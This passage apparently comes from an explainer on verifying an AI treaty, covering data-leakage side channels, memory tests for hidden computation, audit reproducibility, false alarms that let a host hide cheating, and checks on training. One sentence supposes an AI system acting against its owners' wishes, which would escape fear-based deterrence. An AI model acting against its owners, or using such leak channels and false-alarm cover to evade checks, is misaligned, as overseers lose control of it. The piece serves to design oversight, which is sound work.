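Blocking every other way for data to leave is probably impossible. A server can send signals through radio waves, its power cable, sound or heat. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below about 1,000 bits per second with filters, shielding and jamming. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to get out, and a page of text 16 seconds. The system could stop a host from removing a secretly trained AI model, but not from using that model inside the building to design a weapon and sending out a short description.

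The guarded computing facility needs much stricter protection because the inspector's own computers handle readable secrets there. Leaking even a few bits could be serious. However, the facility might fill only three server racks, which are easier to guard than a whole data centre.

To find secret work that stays inside, the inspector could also test whether the servers have spare memory. It would fill the memory with random data and then ask for random pieces at unpredictable moments. A server that had overwritten a piece would have to fetch a copy from another machine, which takes one or two microseconds instead of less than 0.2. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes. Nobody is known to have shown that this test can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a data-centre network.

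### Repeatable results and false alarms

The audits depend on being able to repeat a computation exactly. In comments on the draft, one reader objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would prevent this. Companies would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it, the reader argued, and the extra cost would encourage them to move work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common programs for running language models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published fully repeatable software for its V4 model. The reader accepted this for running finished models, but not for training.

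The same reader raised a problem that exact repetition wouldn't solve. Cankaya wants AI programs in the guarded facility to judge whether the host used its models for forbidden purposes, and such programs make mistakes. With 3,200 checks a day and one false alarm per thousand, the inspector would get more than 1,000 false alarms a year. A host could cheat occasionally and dismiss each detection as another false alarm.

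This weakens the draft's main argument about deterrence. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to escape detection every time, so even imperfect checks can discourage it, but only if the inspector can tell cheating from an error. Cankaya acknowledges the problem and wants the two sides to measure the system's normal errors before they rely on it, and to agree on how an investigation would proceed. Limiting the treaty to rules with clear answers, such as a list of permitted models, would also reduce disputes.

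Another reader noted that the argument depends on a human government's fear of getting caught. The risk of getting caught might not deter an AI system acting against its owners' wishes.

### Why is training harder to check?

A chatbot's answer is a small, separate piece of work. In training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results and adjust the same model, so each step depends on all the steps before it. To repeat one part of training exactly, an inspector might need a saved copy of the model from just before that point and a large share of the original data centre.

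The monitored area would also have to be larger for training than for chatbot answers. For chatbot answers, Cankaya would put a gateway around each group of a few hundred chips. For training, the boundary might have to enclose the whole data centre, or devices would have to sample the very fast links inside it. If the training used several data centres, the inspector would also have to check that everything leaving one arrived at another and went nowhere else. Some newer training methods let groups of chips work alone for long periods and exchange results only occasionally. An inspector might be able to rerun one group's share if the software gave exactly repeatable results.

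Cryptographic proofs of training are less advanced than proofs of finished models' answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a proof for a 512-token sample takes from 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. The host must first commit to the model's parameters, which takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model tested. Training changes the parameters at every step, so the host would need a new commitment for each version the inspector might want to check.

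If states couldn't make such monitoring work, or didn't trust it, they would need cruder methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests they could show each other everything their AI chips were running. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Neither side would then need to trust a verification chip, but both would be unable to use their AI chips, even to serve ordinary customers.
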